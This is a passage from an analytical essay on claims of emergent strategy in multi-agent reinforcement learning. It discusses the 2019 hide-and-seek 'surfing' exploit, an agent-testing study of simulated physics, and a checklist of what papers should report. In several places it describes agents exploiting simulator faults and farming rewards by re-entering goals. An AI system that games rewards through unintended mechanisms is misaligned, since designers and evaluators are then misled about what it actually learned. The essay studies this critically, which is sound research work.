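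The study is also limited evidence that competition keeps producing strategies. Its comparison with the 2019 stages covers only shelter building and ramp use. The hider finished its work before the seeker began, so the two sides could respond to each other only between games.

*AgentGarten* reports no physics exploits. This is weak evidence that its simulator has no exploitable faults, because the agents played so few games and the paper does not describe a search for them. The designers had evidently thought about reward errors in two of its other simulated worlds, a driving task and a sheep-herding task, because the written instructions there say that agents cannot "farm" the score by entering the goal repeatedly.

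If a pretrained agent learned to surf, it might just be remembering accounts of the 2019 experiment. A quirk of a new simulator would be a better test of discovery. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents on a simulated island that state hypotheses about its physics and test them. One agent investigated whether a rock's impact could create cubes. It also compared blocks thrown from the ground with blocks thrown in mid-air, keeping everything else the same, to see whether jumping made them go higher. General knowledge could suggest the second idea, but the agent still had to test whether this world worked that way.

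A simulator fault that nobody has described is unlikely to be in a model's training data, so an agent that finds and exploits it has probably learned something from its environment. However, the resulting skill is less likely to work in other environments because it depends on that fault.

### What a careful paper would report

Before calling an unplanned strategy emergent, researchers should say which of the four claims they are making. The evidence they need depends on the claim:

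- *Expectations*: what they predicted, in a record they made before training. Ronald and colleagues recommend this for anyone who defines emergence as a departure from an observer's expectations.
- *Mechanism*: which rule, force or contact makes the strategy possible, and what shows whether they intended it.
- *Supplied tools*: which actions, objects and penalties they provided, which exploits they repaired during development, and why they left any others in place.
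- *Frequency*: how many training runs produced the strategy, including runs that failed.
- *Two counts*: how many strategies appeared in total, and how many remain without those that depend on an unintended mechanism or answer one that does.
- *Correction*: what happens to the strategy when they correct the mechanism and retrain.
- *Prior knowledge*: for pretrained agents, which strategies the model proposes before its first game, and how well it plays without notes from earlier rounds.

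Baker and colleagues meet several of these standards. They explain how surfing works, say that it surprised them, show results from three independent training runs and list surfing among the unwanted behaviours. But they give their expectations only in hindsight and do not provide a second count. They could have added a sentence saying that agents learned four strategies from mechanics the designers had planned, a fifth from a force whose effect off the ground the designers had not foreseen, and a sixth to stop the fifth.
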